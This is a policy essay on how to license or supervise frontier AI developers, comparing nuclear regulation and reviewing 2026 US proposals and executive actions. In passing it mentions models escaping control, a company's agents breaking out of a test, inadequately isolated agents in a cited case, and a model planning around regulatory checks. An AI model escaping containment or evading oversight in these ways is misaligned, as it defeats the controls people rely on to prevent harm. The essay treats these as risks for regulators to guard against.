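Licensing frontier models is difficult because nobody has an accepted way to show that one is safe. A regulator that insisted on proof would approve nothing, while accepting whatever companies offered would mean endorsing guesswork. But a license can initially cover how a company confines, monitors and stops its models, which regulators can judge even if they can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

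Licensing can also cover too much. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would require Congress to approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more and reapprove them every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A vote in Congress on each large company would be a poor substitute for a technical judgment. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. Some of the proposal's requirements, such as quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, resemble the system discussed here. But it would also add union representatives to boards and split AI developers from infrastructure companies. Whatever their merits, these conditions would give opponents reasons to reject the license that have little to do with model safety.

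### The case for supervision without a license

Lawmakers who don't yet know what rules to write may do better to learn first. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that officials should have broad access to information and discretion over how to act on it. Officials could begin by spreading good practices between companies, and later delay releases or require changes if they found serious risks. They would also see models that companies use internally. Wills acknowledges the dangers, including arbitrary decisions, officials who become too close to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, and hackers who target the regulator for its information.

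But Wills's proposal is closer to a license than its name suggests. It would legally bar developers from certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless they submit to supervision, and supervisors could revoke licenses in extreme cases. Someone who favors licensing could accept almost all of this and disagree only about how much a developer must show before starting such an activity.

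*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI rules apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. This approach suits supervision because a company lasts longer than its models. It suits a company license equally well because the upgrade in the example would be a change at a regulated company whether or not it counted as a new model.

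Anthropic's draft federal bill is closer to supervision without a license. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk in certain categories. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

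The judge would protect against a repeat of the June order, and courts can act within hours in an emergency. The problem is the high threshold. In the upgrade example, officials would suspect that the monitors were inadequate but probably couldn't show a near-term risk on that scale. By the time they could, stopping the model might no longer be enough.

### The case for neither

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any administration that inherits a regulatory choke point will use it as a political tool. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. Voluntary testing requires no new law, and companies have a reason to cooperate if they want the government's help in finding dangerous flaws.

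Events since June 2026 lend the warning some support. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Commerce issued its order to Anthropic ten days later. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*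 (2026), a republished CNBC report.

Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says the framework exempts open-source models and limits companies' own use of a new model during the 30-day review. If so, the government is already restricting internal use under terms the public cannot read.

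This episode is also the best reply to the argument against licensing. The choke point appeared without a licensing law, and companies had fewer protections as a result. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a general permit system without statutory authority. A licensing law could require published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right to go to court. Even so, it would not remove the danger, since Executive Order 14300 shows how far a president can push even the NRC to rewrite its rules.

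Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raised another objection, that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. A year-long review would do serious damage in a field that moves this fast. A 30-day review of occasional major upgrades would do much less damage, especially if the developer could keep improving the model in isolation, but it would still do some. An American license also could not stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model.

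Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating large developers, has proposed private certification instead. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it, the government would license private bodies to set standards, and developers that chose to meet a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing bodies might adapt faster than an agency, but a developer could choose the most lenient one. The proposal mainly concerns misuse by customers, so it would do little about a company's own agents breaking out of a test.

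### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Reactors change slowly, while a frontier developer may replace a model within months. An AI regulator would therefore rely less on the kind of long-run statistics behind the NRC's thresholds and more on people who follow the work as it happens. The Center for American Progress counts only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the clear American leaders, so even a small agency could assign a permanent team to each.

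A reactor license also applies to a machine that stays in one place, whereas a model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours. Revoking a license would do nothing about copies that a thief had taken or the company had published. But a model that customers can use only through the developer's own computers is easier to stop than a nuclear plant. Anthropic turned off two models on 90 minutes' notice, while a reactor operator may need hours to shut down and must then keep cooling the fuel.

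This suggests that the controls should depend on the decision. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a regulator needs a say beforehand. Releasing a model on the developer's own servers is easier to reverse, so the regulator can rely more on supervision if someone would notice trouble quickly. Internal use falls between the two, because a company can stop its agents but may not be able to undo what they have done on other people's systems.

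*Who Can Say No?* lists two further problems. First, a developer can move work across a border, which a utility cannot do with a reactor. Large training runs still need scarce chips and large data centers, so control over computing would make moving harder. Second, a model may be able to understand the check and plan around it, a problem with no close nuclear counterpart.

### A British-style licence

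The British nuclear system offers a way to license companies before anyone has settled the technical rules. A regulator could begin with a few conditions like these invented ones:

- The developer shall make and implement adequate arrangements to stop models in training or testing from reaching outside systems without permission.
- It shall make and implement adequate arrangements to control changes to its models and their safeguards.
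- It shall stop an activity when the regulator directs it to, and restart only with the regulator's consent.

None of these requires a color threshold or an accepted estimate of catastrophic risk. The company would write its own procedures, and breaking them would be an offence. In the Hugging Face case, an inspector could have found that OpenAI had not isolated its agents adequately, without deciding how dangerous the model was. The early-July outage alone would not have required consent to restart testing, but the regulator could have ordered a stop if its inspectors had heard what another team had seen in May.

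It is hard to judge what is "adequate" in a young industry. ONR can compare a nuclear operator with established good practice, but AI developers have little of it. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which could supply some good practice. But ARI is right that those who benefit from weak rules should not set them. A regulator with access to every leading developer could compare their arrangements and expect the others to match the best, unless a company showed that its own method worked as well. Companies would complain, as British nuclear operators do, that the standard kept rising.

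Britain could not get the full benefit of such a licence by acting alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that strict national rules could deny people in the UK AI's benefits without doing much to reduce global risks. The leading developers do most of their work elsewhere, so Britain would mainly control access to its own market, while the United States could license the training itself.

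The ten-year review would also have to become more frequent. A developer could reassess its whole safety case every year, and sooner if a model's abilities exceeded the range the regulator had accepted.
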